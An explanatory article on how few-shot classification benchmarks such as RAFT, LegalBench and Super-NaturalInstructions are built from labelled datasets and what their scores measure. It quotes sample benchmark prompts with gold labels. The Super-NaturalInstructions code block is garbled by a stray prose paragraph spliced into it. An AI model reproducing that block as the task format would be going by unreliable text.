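# Few-shot classification benchmarks for language models: how they are built from labelled datasets and what they measure

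## What a few-shot classification benchmark is

A few-shot classification benchmark tests how well a language model can assign each of many texts one label from a fixed list after seeing a few labelled examples. Researchers usually build one from existing labelled datasets, often created for purposes unrelated to language models. *RAFT* (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021), short for Real-world Annotated Few-shot Tasks, brings together eleven such tasks. In one, from the semiconductor industry, the model is given the name of an institution that has contributed papers to chip conferences and must decide whether it is a university, a company or a research institute.

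Ought, the non-profit behind the benchmark, also published its code. Ought's *raft baselines* (2021) contains the prompt for this task, that is, the whole text that the model receives. With the instruction reworded, three of the 50 examples kept and the paper titles left out, it looks like this:

```
Classify each institution, taken from a list of contributors to
semiconductor conferences, as a university, a company or a
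research institute.
Possible labels:
1. company
2. research institute
3. university

Organization name: North Carolina State Univ., Raleigh, NC, USA
Label: university

Organization name: IBM Systems Group, Austin, TX
Label: company

Organization name: imec, Heverlee, Belgium
Label: research institute

Organization name: Portland Technology Development, Hillsboro, OR, USA
Label:
```

The opening sentence is the instruction. The numbered list gives the label set, which is the set of allowed answers, and each entry is a label name. The three institutions that come with their answers are the examples, also called demonstrations or shots. Portland Technology Development is the target item, which the model has to classify, and the prompt ends where its label should go. A language model continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so after three names, each followed by a label,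 the most likely continuation is a fourth label.

To run the benchmark, a script sends the model a prompt for each target item and compares the model's continuation with the gold label, which is the answer recorded in the dataset. The target items make up the test set, which in this case contains 449 institutions. In the simplest scheme, the score is the share of items for which the model's answer matches the gold label.

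Gold labels are less reliable than their name suggests. The Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung had collected the institutions to find out which countries' organisations contributed most to semiconductor research. According to Alex and colleagues, three paid contractors then chose a type for each institution, and the majority choice became the gold label. Ought's full prompt includes the same pair of affiliations twice, in different orders. The gold label is "company" when the firm Advanced Circuit Pursuit comes before ETH, the Zurich university, and "university" when the order is reversed. Both answers are defensible, but the instruction has no rule for joint affiliations, so a model can only guess which one the contractors chose. In the version of the dataset on Hugging Face, the gold label for North Carolina State is the number 3, which somebody has to convert back to "university".

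### Examples in the prompt, or changes to the weights

The model does the task from the instruction and examples in such a prompt, without any change to its weights, the numbers set during training. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) called this in-context learning in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. The older method, fine-tuning, changes a trained model's weights by training it further on labelled items for one task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of them.

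Brown and colleagues divided in-context learning by the number of examples in the prompt. A zero-shot prompt has an instruction and no examples, a one-shot prompt has one example, and a few-shot prompt has as many as fit in the model's context window. For GPT-3, whose window held 2,048 tokens, that was usually between 10 and 100 examples. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same distinctions and says that zero-shot learning involves no learning in the traditional sense.

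In 2020, fine-tuned models had the best results on most benchmarks. Fine-tuning required a new dataset for every task, and there was a risk that the model would learn accidental patterns in that dataset that don't hold elsewhere. Few-shot prompting reduced the labelled data to a few dozen items, and many of GPT-3's few-shot results came close to those of fine-tuned models. Zero-shot prompting needs no labelled data, but an instruction alone can leave the form of the answer unclear. Brown and colleagues give the example of someone who is asked for a table of world records in the 200 metres and can't tell what it should contain.

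The term "in-context learning" leaves open whether a model learns from the examples in its prompt. Brown and colleagues meant it to cover both working out a new task from the prompt and only recognising a task the model met in training.

Bragg, Cohan and colleagues (2021) define the set-up more exactly in *FLEX*. A few-shot problem, which they call an "episode", consists of a label set, a small labelled training set and a test set that shares no items with the training set. For each class, the shot, K, is the number of training items with that label. In the prompt above, K is 1 for all three classes. In Ought's full version, K is 38 for "company" and 6 for each of the others. A class is zero-shot if its K is 0, so a prompt can be few-shot for some classes and zero-shot for the rest. For example, RAFT's banking task has 77 classes and 50 labelled items, so at least 27 classes have no examples.

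### Why benchmark makers reuse labelled datasets

A test needs correct answers, and producing them takes money or expert time, so it helps to start from a dataset that already has them. Banking77, the source of RAFT's banking task, consists of customer queries that its makers had already sorted by what the customer wanted, and it supplied RAFT with 5,000 test items. The benchmark maker then has to write an instruction, make sure the labels have sensible names and set some items aside as examples.

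Classification answers are also easy to score, since a program only has to compare two short strings. This doesn't work for summaries or translations, because many different ones can be good. Bragg et al. and Alex et al. both cite the reliability of automatic scoring as a reason for using only classification tasks.

Because the answers and the marking method are already in place, a benchmark can include many tasks. Ye, Lin and Ren (2021), in *CrossFit*, drew 160 tasks, classification and others, from a public library of 626 datasets. Preparing each task can still take hours. Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, used datasets that already had instructions and answers, and still spent roughly 5 to 34 hours curating each task.

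Reusing old datasets has become more of a problem as models have grown, because the answers are often public. The test labels for nine of RAFT's eleven datasets are publicly available, so they may have been in the web text a model was trained on. Researchers call this contamination. Brown and colleagues had already found a few datasets where it could have inflated GPT-3's results, and they either flagged those results or left them out.

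### From GPT-3 to RAFT

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on more than two dozen existing datasets. For most tasks in SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, they drew a new set of examples for every test item, which made the test hard for others to repeat. Schick and Schütze (2020), in *It's Not Just Size That Matters*, therefore picked 32 labelled items at random for each of the eight tasks, added unlabelled text and released the result as FewGLUE. They wanted to know whether a small fine-tuned model could match GPT-3. Their method rewrites each task as a fill-in-the-blank question and fine-tunes on the 32 items. With a model of 223 million parameters, it averaged 74.0 on the test sets, against 71.8 for GPT-3. The best model trained on the full datasets scored 89.3. Schick and Schütze built FewGLUE to compare two methods, but Alex and colleagues later described it as a tool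 for pinpointing where models fall short. The gap between the few-shot scores and 89.3 shows why it could serve that purpose.

The benchmarks of 2021 had more varied aims. CrossFit was meant to measure transfer between tasks, that is, whether training on some tasks makes a model better at learning others from a few labelled examples. Ye and colleagues trained a model on 120 tasks and then fine-tuned it on 20 unseen ones, where it did on average 35% better, in relative terms, than the same model without the earlier training. Mishra and colleagues built Natural Instructions to measure instruction following. The dataset reuses instructions that researchers had written for crowdworkers, and it tests whether a model trained on some of these tasks can do another from its instructions. Models that were given the instructions generalised 19% better than models that weren't.

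FLEX tried to measure four kinds of transfer under one set of rules: to new classes, to new subject areas, to new tasks, and directly from pretraining without training on related tasks. Separate groups had been studying these with separate tests, and Bragg and colleagues complained that nobody knew which technique worked best, or whether any of them beat a simple baseline. RAFT had a practical aim, to test whether models would soon do the classification work that people give to research assistants, and its tasks and rules were chosen to resemble that work. CLUES, from Mukherjee and colleagues, followed in November 2021 with the more general aim of encouraging models that generalise from a few examples.

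"Few-shot" meant different things in these projects. In FewGLUE and CrossFit the labelled items served for fine-tuning, so a score from either measures a training method as much as a model. The number of labelled items varied as well:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Labelled items per task |
|---|---|---|
| FewGLUE | 8, from SuperGLUE | 32 in total |
| CrossFit | 160, from public datasets | 16 per class (classification tasks) |
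| Natural Instructions | 61, from nine crowdsourced datasets | about 7 within the directions, some of them deliberately wrong |
| FLEX | 20 datasets | 0 to 5 per class |
| RAFT | 11 | 50 in total |

The 77-class banking task has 50 labelled training items in RAFT, which fixes the total number, but would have 1,232 under CrossFit's rule, which fixes the number per class.

### After instruction tuning

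GPT-3 in 2020 was a base model, trained only to continue text, so the examples had to show both what the task was and what an answer should look like. Instruction-tuned models are further trained to follow instructions and depend on examples much less. In its evaluation library *simple evals*, OpenAI calls few-shot prompts "carryovers" from the testing of base models and favours zero-shot prompts in which the model reasons before it answers. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) supports this for reasoning problems, finding that strong models seldom did better with worked examples than without and that the examples mostly set the format of the output.

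*TextReasoningBench* (2026) compares classification prompts that contain no examples with prompts that contain four. The examples made little difference to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. When the model reasoned step by step, its macro-F1, which weights every class equally, rose from 86.69 to 88.06 on news topics and from 95.31 to 96.22 on the sentiment of film reviews. Its sarcasm detection improved by nearly 4%, which suggests that examples still help where the boundary between classes is subjective. The much smaller Qwen3-8B often gained more than 10%, but the examples made it worse at sorting questions by type when it answered directly.

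Studies disagree somewhat about which models benefit from examples. *FewMMBench* (2026), which tests models on images together with text, found small gains for instruction-tuned models and sometimes double-digit gains for base models. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) concludes that examples help both types and that base models rely on them less. Its evidence for base models is weak, because across five base models and two sets of calculation problems, one of school mathematics and one medical, examples raised the score in five of the ten cases and lowered it in the other five. Neither study is about text classification, for which the *TextReasoningBench* figures are the better guide.

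Testing of frontier models has largely moved away from few-shot classification. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 12* traces the change from few-shot prompts to agentic sandboxes, closed environments in which a model uses tools to work through a longer task. RAFT's leaderboard, on Ought's Hugging Face page, now shows a runtime error. But researchers still build tests from old labelled datasets. *TextReasoningBench*, for example, takes its items from datasets that are years older than the models. Even without examples in the prompt, the score still depends on the instruction, the label names, the gold labels and the mix of classes in the test set.

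If a model scores 80% on the semiconductor dataset, it has correctly classified 80% of the institutions left after the dataset's makers deleted every one whose name contained "universit". They deleted these because they thought any language model would get them right, so the score doesn't measure accuracy on all the institutions that the Berlin researchers needed to sort. Of the 50 examples in Ought's prompt, 38 are companies, so a program that always printed "company" would get 76% of them right without reading the names. Some of the remaining credit depends on guessing which of two affiliations the contractors based their label on.

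## Turning a labelled dataset into a task

The "universit" deletion was one of many decisions involved in turning a labelled dataset into a task that a script can run. The benchmark maker has to choose the dataset and the fields to show, set items aside as examples, fix the label set, write the instruction and decide what to keep hidden. Several of these choices make the task easier or harder, and some change what the score measures. RAFT is a good example because Alex and colleagues wrote down most of their choices.

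### Choosing the datasets

To find datasets for RAFT, Alex and colleagues put out a call for collaborators, approached people who used the classification feature of Elicit, Ought's research tool, and searched two public libraries of datasets. They had four criteria. The texts had to occur naturally, which ruled out data generated to test language models. Correct labels had to be valuable in themselves, so that somebody would want research assistants to do the labelling if it were fast and cheap enough. The mix of classes had to be realistic, so heavily unbalanced datasets stayed in. The answers could not be too easy to find with a web search, because RAFT lets systems search the web.

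The last criterion ruled out LIAR, a collection of political statements with verdicts from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. A system could have scored 100% by searching the site. The same statements would be a hard test for a system without web access, so the benchmark maker has to set the rule on web access before choosing datasets.

Eleven datasets remained:

| Dataset | What the system has to decide | Classes | Test items |
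|---|---|---|---|
| ADE Corpus V2 | whether a sentence from a medical case report concerns an adverse drug effect | 2 | 5,000 |
| Banking77 | what a bank customer wants | 77 | 5,000 |
| NeurIPS impact statement risks | whether the impact statement of a machine-learning paper mentions a harmful application | 2 | 150 |
| OneStopEnglish | for which of three levels of English learner a teacher rewrote a news article | 3 | 516 |
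| Overruling | whether a sentence from a legal text overturns an earlier decision | 2 | 2,350 |
| Semiconductor org types | whether an institution is a university, a company or a research institute | 3 | 449 |
| Systematic review inclusion | whether a paper passes screening for a review of research on charitable giving | 2 | 2,243 |
| TAI safety research | whether a publication belongs in a bibliography on the safety of transformative AI | 2 | 1,639 |
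| Terms of Service | whether a clause is potentially unfair to consumers | 2 | 5,000 |
| TweetEval Hate | whether a tweet contains hate speech against immigrants or women | 2 | 2,966 |
| Twitter complaints | whether a tweet contains a complaint | 2 | 3,399 |

All the texts in RAFT are in English, and three of its eleven tasks involve sorting research papers. Alex and colleagues acknowledge that their second criterion is subjective and that the organisations they worked with were mostly in technology and policy. RAFT's average score therefore measures performance on the work of a particular group of people.

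The "universit" deletion also conflicts with the third criterion, because it makes universities rarer in the test than in the original list. Dropping easy items is sensible for ranking models, but it lowers the score. If 30% of the original names had contained "universit", a model that classified all of those correctly and 80% of the rest would have scored 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8, or 86%, on the full list. The 30% is invented because the dataset's documentation doesn't give the number of deletions, and without it nobody can convert the published score to a score on the full list.

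### Choosing the fields

Datasets often include more about each item than its text. A row in the TAI safety dataset has a title, an abstract, a web address, a year, an item type, an author and the name of the publication. In the row that Alex and colleagues print as an example, the publication is the AI Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, and the gold label is "TAI safety research". A model could probably label this row correctly from the web address alone.

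Whether to show such a field depends on the purpose of the test. A person compiling the bibliography would see the address and could reasonably use it. But if the aim is to test whether a model can apply written criteria to an abstract, the address should be removed because it provides a shortcut. RAFT includes all the fields and leaves the choice to whoever writes the prompt, so two systems with different scores may have received different fields.

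### Setting the split

Alex and colleagues chose 50 labelled items per task because, in their experience with Elicit's users, people will label about that many when they have a few thousand texts to sort. They drew the 50 at random because a person with unlabelled texts can't pick a balanced set without labelling them first.

Random drawing covers rare classes poorly. If a class makes up a share *p* of the data, the chance that none of the 50 examples belongs to it is about (1 − *p*)^50. This is 8% for a class with a 5% share and 36% for one with a 2% share.

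There is no separate validation set of extra labelled items for comparing prompts or settings. Earlier benchmarks often allowed one, and Alex and colleagues cite Perez, Kiela and Cho's argument that this had made few-shot methods look better than they were. Someone with only 50 labelled texts has to use those 50 for every choice.

Where a test set had more than 5,000 items, they kept a random 5,000. This reduces precision only slightly. An accuracy of *p* on *n* test items has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so a score of 80% has a 95% margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points with 5,000 items. With the 150 impact statements, the margin is 6.4 points, so two models' scores would have to differ by a lot for the dataset to distinguish them.

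Duplicates should be removed before the split, since otherwise the same text can appear both as an example and as a target item. In the semiconductor dataset, repeated organisation names were deleted, but the reversed pair of affiliations described earlier remained, presumably because the two strings differ.

### Fixing the label set

Where a dataset had no textual labels, Alex and colleagues added some according to their "best understanding of the task". A textual label gives a model more information than a 0 or 1, but a badly chosen one can mislead it.

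Conversion can also merge classes. The guidelines for the Terms of Service data distinguish clauses that are clearly fair, potentially unfair and clearly unfair. RAFT uses only two classes, so its instruction adds a rule that clearly unfair clauses count as potentially unfair. Without that rule, a model that followed the guidelines correctly could give an answer outside the label set. The hate-speech task still has a mismatch between its guidelines and its labels. Its guidelines on immigrants tell annotators to answer "Yes" or "No", but the labels in RAFT are "hate speech" and "not hate speech".

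The systematic review task has a subtler mismatch between its instruction and its labels. The instruction is to identify papers that belong in the review, but the gold label is whether the paper passed screening. Reviewers usually screen on titles and abstracts and reject more papers after reading them in full, so a model could correctly exclude a paper and still be marked wrong.

### From annotation guidelines to an instruction

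Alex and colleagues based their instructions on the datasets' publications or, for new datasets, on conversations with their creators. The instructions vary greatly in length. Banking77's has 18 words. It describes the text as a bank customer's query to be classified into one of 77 categories but doesn't define any of them, so a system can rely only on the examples and label names such as "change_pin".

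The instruction for TAI safety research has more than 300 words. It first defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A publication then has to meet these criteria:

- Concern about good outcomes from transformative AI motivated the work, which would probably not exist otherwise.
- It has substantial content on safety as well as on what AI systems can do. Work on self-driving cars is generally out, and work on the foundations of decision theory for advanced AI is generally in.
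- Its intended readers are researchers, which excludes popular books but not Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.
- It passes a low bar for quality. Blog posts must also be well known in the field.

The labelling rules, which don't require peer review, come from a bibliography that Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel assembled, partly to help donors judge the output of safety organisations. The rules settle many borderline cases that the label name leaves open. But a model given only a title and an abstract can't determine an author's motives or a blog post's reputation from them. Even with the guidelines copied into its prompt, it lacks some of the evidence the annotators had.

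Alex and colleagues compared task-specific instructions with a bare list of labels, using GPT-3 and the 50 labelled items of each task. With the instructions, average F1 rose from 0.55 to 0.59. It rose from 0.44 to 0.69 on Terms of Service but only from 0.46 to 0.48 on TAI safety research, and it fell from 0.80 to 0.75 on adverse drug effects. With 50 items per task, the differences on individual tasks are rough estimates, but they suggest that instructions help most when they contain distinctions that a reader couldn't guess but can check against the text.

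Instructions and examples can also disagree. RAFT's human annotators were told to follow the examples when this happened, but a benchmark maker who notices such a conflict would do better to remove it.

### Super-NaturalInstructions: one format for 1,616 tasks

RAFT's instructions have no common structure, which is manageable with eleven tasks. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, needed one, because 88 contributors supplied 1,616 tasks in 55 languages. They simplified the format of the earlier Natural Instructions. Every task has a definition, some positive examples with correct outputs, some negative examples with wrong outputs, and a set of instances, which are the items to solve. Each example comes with a short explanation. One classification task looks like this, with the wording slightly changed:

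```
Definition: Read two statements. Judge whether the second is the
cause or the effect of the first. Answer "cause" or "effect".

Positive example
Input: The women met for coffee. They wanted to catch up.
Output: cause
Explanation: They met because they wanted to catch up.

A task built from a labelled dataset can include a negative example, which pairs an input with a wrong output and explains the error. Suppose the task is to decide whether the second sentence describes a cause or an effect of the first, and the input is "My body cast a shadow on the grass. The sun was rising." The output "effect" is wrong because the shadow did not make the sun rise.

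Instance
Input: She put up with her friend's moods. She knew that the
friend was going through a bad patch.
Acceptable outputs: cause
```

A negative example can show a mistake in reasoning, as here, or a mistake in form. In a task with the answers "A" and "B", one negative example has the output "(A)", which is wrong only because of the brackets.

Wang and colleagues measured what each element adds by training versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on different combinations and testing them on tasks left out of training. They scored word overlap with the reference answer, out of 100. The definition alone gave 45.0, and adding two positive examples raised the score to 54.3. Adding two negative examples left it unchanged, and adding explanations as well lowered it to 52.6. These were small, specially trained models, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but it gives no reason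 to spend much effort on negative examples.

Contributors to Super-NaturalInstructions could build tasks from public datasets, by-products of crowdsourcing projects or simple synthetic problems. Wang and colleagues encouraged them to reuse the instructions given to the original annotators. An automatic check looked for missing fields, duplicate instances and heavily unbalanced labels. One or two experts then reviewed each task, usually over four to six rounds, and three crowdworkers commented on the wording of English tasks. The task definitions average 57 words, compared with 134 in Natural Instructions.

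Besides running the automatic check, Wang and colleagues balanced the labels of the test tasks, which RAFT does not do. A program that always gives the same answer therefore scores about the same as random guessing. Balancing makes scores easier to interpret, but the scores can't show how well a model would perform on a realistic set of texts in which one in forty matters.

Contributors chose the wording of the labels. Among the sample tasks, one uses "cause" and "effect", another "True" and "False", and a third 47 names in capitals such as "ORDER_PIZZA". A task on whether one sentence follows from another uses "1" and "0", and only the definition states what each number means. Without examples, a model can't do that task unless it uses the definition, whereas the labels "cause" and "effect" are largely self-explanatory.

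### LegalBench: recasting legal data

Later benchmark makers combined the open call for tasks with RAFT's small training sets. Guha, Ho and colleagues (2022) published 44 legal reasoning tasks in *LegalBench* and invited lawyers and computer scientists to add more. The full version of *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) has 162 tasks from 36 sources, which include public datasets, unreleased data that legal scholars had coded for their own research, and new data.

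The public datasets often needed rebuilding. CUAD is a set of contracts in which lawyers marked the passages containing certain kinds of clause, and it was originally meant to test whether a model could find those passages in a long document. Guha and colleagues turned it into 38 yes-or-no tasks, one for each kind of clause. In one of them, the model reads a single clause and decides whether it gives a party the right to audit the other's books. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1 each averaged at least 88% balanced accuracy on these tasks. Because the conversion removed the search, these results show that the models could recognise a clause somebody had already cut out of the contract, but not that they could find it in a hundred pages.

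Two of RAFT's source datasets also appear in LegalBench. Overruling is essentially the same task in both. The terms-of-service data became a two-class task in RAFT and a task with several categories of clause in LegalBench, so scores on the two versions are not comparable.

Guha and colleagues also tested how to word an instruction. For five tasks, they tested GPT-3.5 with both the formal instructions given to the legally trained annotators and a plain-language version. The model did significantly better with the plain version on four tasks, by up to 21 points of balanced accuracy, and substantially worse on the fifth. In a second experiment, they compared naming a legal rule with spelling it out. Spelling it out improved performance considerably on some tasks, and made no difference or did slight harm on others. These results show that the annotators' wording is not automatically the best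 prompt and that a low score may reflect the phrasing, though five tasks and one model from 2023 can't establish that plain language is generally better.

The three benchmarks compare as follows:

| | RAFT | Super-NaturalInstructions | LegalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples per task | 50, drawn at random | on average 2.8 correct and 2.4 incorrect | 2 to 8, drawn at random |
| Items for testing | 150 to 5,000 | at most 100 per test task | at least 50 per task, including examples |
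| Unbalanced labels | kept | screened out, test tasks balanced | kept |
| Label wording | words, added where missing | chosen by contributors, including 0/1 and A/B | often "Yes" and "No" |

LegalBench uses balanced accuracy to account for class imbalance. Its smallest tasks are a weakness because a score of 80% on 50 items has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Guha and colleagues restricted the benchmark to questions with one objectively correct answer. This makes the gold labels more dependable but excludes cases on which lawyers disagree, which are a large part of legal work.

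### What to hide, and whether systems may train on the rest

RAFT publishes the test texts and withholds the labels. Entrants upload their predicted labels, and the organisers planned to score them once a week to limit what entrants could learn from repeated submissions. Withholding labels works only if they are not available elsewhere. For the nine datasets with public labels, Alex and colleagues relied on the labels being hard to find and on asking people not to look. This gives little protection against a system with web access. Guha and colleagues instead list which tasks were already online. They identify 101 of the 162 tasks as coming from previously published datasets, so a reader can exclude those or check whether a model does better on them.

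Alex and colleagues encourage entrants to train on the published texts without labels, since people with texts to classify usually have all of them available. Others consider this unfair. Dubey (2024), in *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data*, quotes both sides. A standard statistics textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman allows some preliminary processing of test data on the ground that it doesn't involve the labels. Gururangan and colleagues objected to a result on film reviews because it used word representations trained on the test set. Moscovich and Rosset had found that such preliminary processing could bias results on tabular data in either direction.

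Dubey tested the question on 25 classification tasks with two older models, BERT and GPT-2. For each task, the experiment drew 50 or 100 labelled training items, a test set of 50 to 500 items, and an equally large set of extra texts without labels. It then compared three procedures:

1. Fine-tune the model on the labelled items and test it.
2. First train the model to predict words in the extra texts, then fine-tune and test as before.
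3. Do the same with the test texts in place of the extra texts.

The gap between the first and second procedures is the benefit of training on unlabelled text. The gap between the second and third is any unfair advantage from using the test texts themselves. Dubey repeated the comparison 20 to 100 times per task with fresh draws. The average benefit was between 2.2 and 6.3 percentage points, depending on the model and the sample sizes. The average advantage from the test texts was between −0.4 and +0.5 points and followed no pattern. Averaged over all settings, this advantage was positive for 12 tasks and negative for 13, and below one point for every task. The result was the same when Mistral 7B was trained on complete prompts and answered without examples.

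This is good evidence that training on unlabelled test text doesn't inflate accuracy on further texts of the same kind. Dubey did not test every method that RAFT's rule allows, however. The study left out methods that guess labels for the test texts and then train on the guesses, as Schick and Schütze's method can, and systems that a person adjusts by hand after reading the test texts. It also didn't look at test text in a model's original training data.

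A fairness problem also remains when only one of two models has trained on the benchmark's texts. Dubey points out that this model may gain several points that hold only for similar texts. The gain is real for a team that wants to classify exactly those texts, and RAFT's rule is right for that purpose. But the higher score is misleading to a reader who uses the leaderboard to judge which model is better in general.

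Most benchmarks have one fixed set of training examples per task. In the same study, Dubey kept only one random draw per task and repeated the analysis 500 times. In 47% of the repetitions, using the test texts appeared to have a significant effect, positive or negative, though the full data showed none. Guha and colleagues saw similar instability when they prompted two models with five different random sets of four examples. On the Overruling task, the smaller model scored more than 20 points higher with the best set than with the worst. Dubey recommends that few-shot benchmarks include several independent sets of training examples. RAFT has one set of 50 per task, so its scores can't be used to measure how much results depend on the draw.

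### What a benchmark should document

RAFT and LegalBench both use datasheets, a standard questionnaire about a dataset's origin, contents and permitted uses. RAFT has them for three of its eleven datasets and refers readers to the original publications for the others. Even the licence can be unclear: Alex and colleagues list the Overruling and Terms of Service data as unlicensed, while Guha and colleagues list their versions under a Creative Commons licence. A reader who wants to interpret a score, or repeat the test, needs at least the following:

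- the source of the texts, who labelled them and why, and the licence
- every rule for removing items, with the number removed
- the fields available and the fields shown to the model
- how the makers drew the examples and the test set, and how many items of each class are in both
- the original labels, and how they map onto the label names in the task
- the full instruction, alongside the guidelines and information that the annotators had
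- which texts and labels were already online, and since when
- whether systems may search the web, train on the test texts or use other labelled data
- scores for several different sets of examples

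## Building the prompt and reading off the answer

Once the items, label set and instruction are chosen, a script combines them into a prompt for each target item and converts the model's output into a label. Choices made at either step can change a score by more than the gap between two competing models. Alex and colleagues published tests of several of these choices for the GPT-3 baseline in RAFT.

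### Fitting the parts into the context window

Alex and colleagues copied the annotators' instructions into the prompt, shortening them by hand if they were too long to fit. They left out fields that were unlikely to help GPT-3, such as web addresses and authors' names, and put the most important remaining fields first, so that cutting a long item removed the least useful text.

Cutting was necessary because of GPT-3's 2,048-token window. If the instruction takes *I* tokens and the separators between the parts take *S*, then *E* = 2,048 − *I* − *S* tokens remain. The script reserves a quarter of *E* for the target item and divides the other three quarters equally among the *N* examples. An instruction of 150 tokens and separators of 98, for instance, leave 1,800 tokens:

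| Examples in the prompt | Tokens for the target item | Tokens for each example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 450 | 270 |
| 10 | 450 | 135 |
| 25 | 450 | 54 |
| 49 | 450 | 27 |

A token is about three quarters of an English word, so 54 tokens are about 40 words. That is enough for most tweets but only the first sentence or two of a news article. The script shortens an example's text but never its label, so the prompt may pair the label "advanced" with a fragment too short to show how difficult the article was.

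### RAFT's tests of its own prompt

To compare settings, Alex and colleagues used leave-one-out validation. GPT-3 classified each of a task's 50 labelled items in turn, with examples taken from the other 49. Averaged over the eleven tasks, the F1 scores were:

| What varied | Setting | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction (20 random examples) | list of labels only | 0.551 |
| | task-specific instruction | 0.593 |
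| Choice of examples (20, with the task-specific instruction) | random | 0.593 |
| | most similar to the target item | 0.622 |
| Number of examples (similar ones, with the task-specific instruction) | 5 | 0.611 |
| | 10 | 0.593 |
| | 25 | 0.617 |
| | 49 | 0.598 |

The number of examples made little difference to the average score, but adding examples helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Going from 5 to 25 examples raised F1 from 0.688 to 0.862 on Twitter complaints and lowered it from 0.789 to 0.548 on Terms of Service. Alex and colleagues attribute such differences to the token budget, since tasks with long texts do better with a few nearly complete examples. The graded news articles fit this explanation, with an F1 of 0.528 for 5 examples and 0.394 for 49. The impact statements don't, since they are also long but did best with 25. With so few items per task, much of this variation may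 be due to chance.

### Writing and placing the instruction

Later experiments support the use of both an instruction and examples. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) compared minimal prompts, which give the text and little else, with prompts that state the task and list the labels. They wrote ten versions of each kind and tested them on the base and instruction-tuned versions of five small open models. When the models had to write out an answer, the minimal prompts often scored below random guessing, because a model that receives only a film review tends to continue it. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 20 to 30% between minimal prompts and by 2 to 3% between prompts that included the task and labels.

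The full prompts did not always do better than the minimal ones on text classification. On news topics, they did worse with every model when the script compared label probabilities instead of reading a written answer. Adding two examples per class was the most reliable fix, and it worked best with instruction-tuned models and full instructions.

Accuracy can also depend on where the instruction is placed. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested five instruction-tuned models of 3 to 8 billion weights on news topics and film-review sentiment. Moving the instruction away from the text lowered accuracy in all ten combinations of model and dataset, by 6 to 47 points. The largest drop was for Llama-3.2-3B on news topics, from 74.7% to 27.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four topics. The same change had almost no effect on reasoning questions.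 Karmakar and Chatterjee suggest that models treat a short text separated from its instruction as something to continue, but they didn't test this. The comparison somewhat favours placing the instruction next to the text, because one of the three prompts averaged for that position contained examples. Few benchmark reports state where the instruction was placed, though a drop of this size could reverse most rankings of small models.

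### Selecting the examples

The examples in a prompt can be static, meaning the same for every target item, or dynamic, meaning selected separately for each one. RAFT's baseline selects them dynamically, using a small model to search the labelled items for those closest in meaning to the target item, so a tweet about a late parcel appears with other tweets about deliveries.

Similar examples raised RAFT's average by 0.029, with gains on six tasks, losses on four and a tie on one. The benefit looks larger on a newer model. In *Learn to Select*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-7B eight examples on seven classification tasks. Average accuracy was 76.33% with random examples, 80.48% with examples that shared words with the target item, and 81.55% with examples close in meaning. Most of the gain came from two tasks. Accuracy rose from 73.95% to 92.45% on telling subjective from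 objective sentences, and from 68.12% to 75.71% on classifying news topics. On film-review sentiment, it rose by less than a point with two classes and by 5.3 points with five. The examples came from training sets of 3,394 to 392,702 labelled items, where close matches are easy to find, so the gain would probably be smaller with RAFT's 50 labelled items.

*Learning to Search Effective Example Sequences for In-Context Learning* (Gao, Sinha and Das, 2025) points out that the choice, number and order of the examples also interact. Five items can be chosen from 50 and ordered in more than 254 million ways, too many to test. Order matters partly because it changes which label a model tends to predict. For a benchmark, a static prompt is easier to publish and repeat, while a dynamic one is closer to what a careful user would build. Others can reproduce a score from a dynamic prompt only if the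 benchmark maker also releases the selection code and the search model.

### The number of examples with long context windows

Longer context windows have largely removed the token limit that shaped RAFT's prompts. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, has a stated window of 128,000 tokens, which would allow more than 2,500 for each of RAFT's 50 examples.

*Seeing the Unseen* (2026) tested prompts with 0 to 128 examples. Performance on two-class tasks improved little after about 16 to 32 examples, but performance on tasks with many classes was still improving at 128. This is unsurprising, since 128 examples of a 77-class task average fewer than two per class.

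Adding too many examples can also lower accuracy. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), accuracy rose with the number of examples, peaked and then declined, with a steep drop beyond 900. Length itself may be part of the cause. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that padding between the evidence and the question lowered performance even when the model could retrieve all the evidence. Padding is less useful than labelled examples, so this result shows that extra length can lower performance, but not how many examples are best.

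Most few-shot benchmarks provide far fewer than 900 labelled items to use as examples. Cost also limits how many examples a prompt can include. Fifty examples of 270 tokens each add 13,500 tokens to every prompt, or 67.5 million over a test set of 5,000 items. Running GPT-3 on RAFT's 28,712 test items, with prompts of at most 2,048 tokens, cost Alex and colleagues about $2,600.

### Comparing label probabilities

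A language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A script can use these probabilities to choose a label without having the model write anything.

RAFT's baseline scores each class using only the first token of its label. It retrieves GPT-3's 100 most likely next tokens, assigns each class the probability of its label's first token and rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose that after "Portland Technology Development" the probabilities are 0.45 for "company", 0.30 for "university" and 0.05 for "research", the first token of "research institute". Dividing each by their sum, 0.80, gives 0.56, 0.38 and 0.06, so the baseline outputs "company".

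Scoring each label by its first token fails when two labels begin with the same token. Banking77 has labels such as "card_arrival" and "card_linking", which would receive identical scores. Alex and colleagues therefore put a number before each of the 77 labels so that the first token differed. The model then has to match the query to a label in the list and also predict that label's number, which the original task doesn't require.

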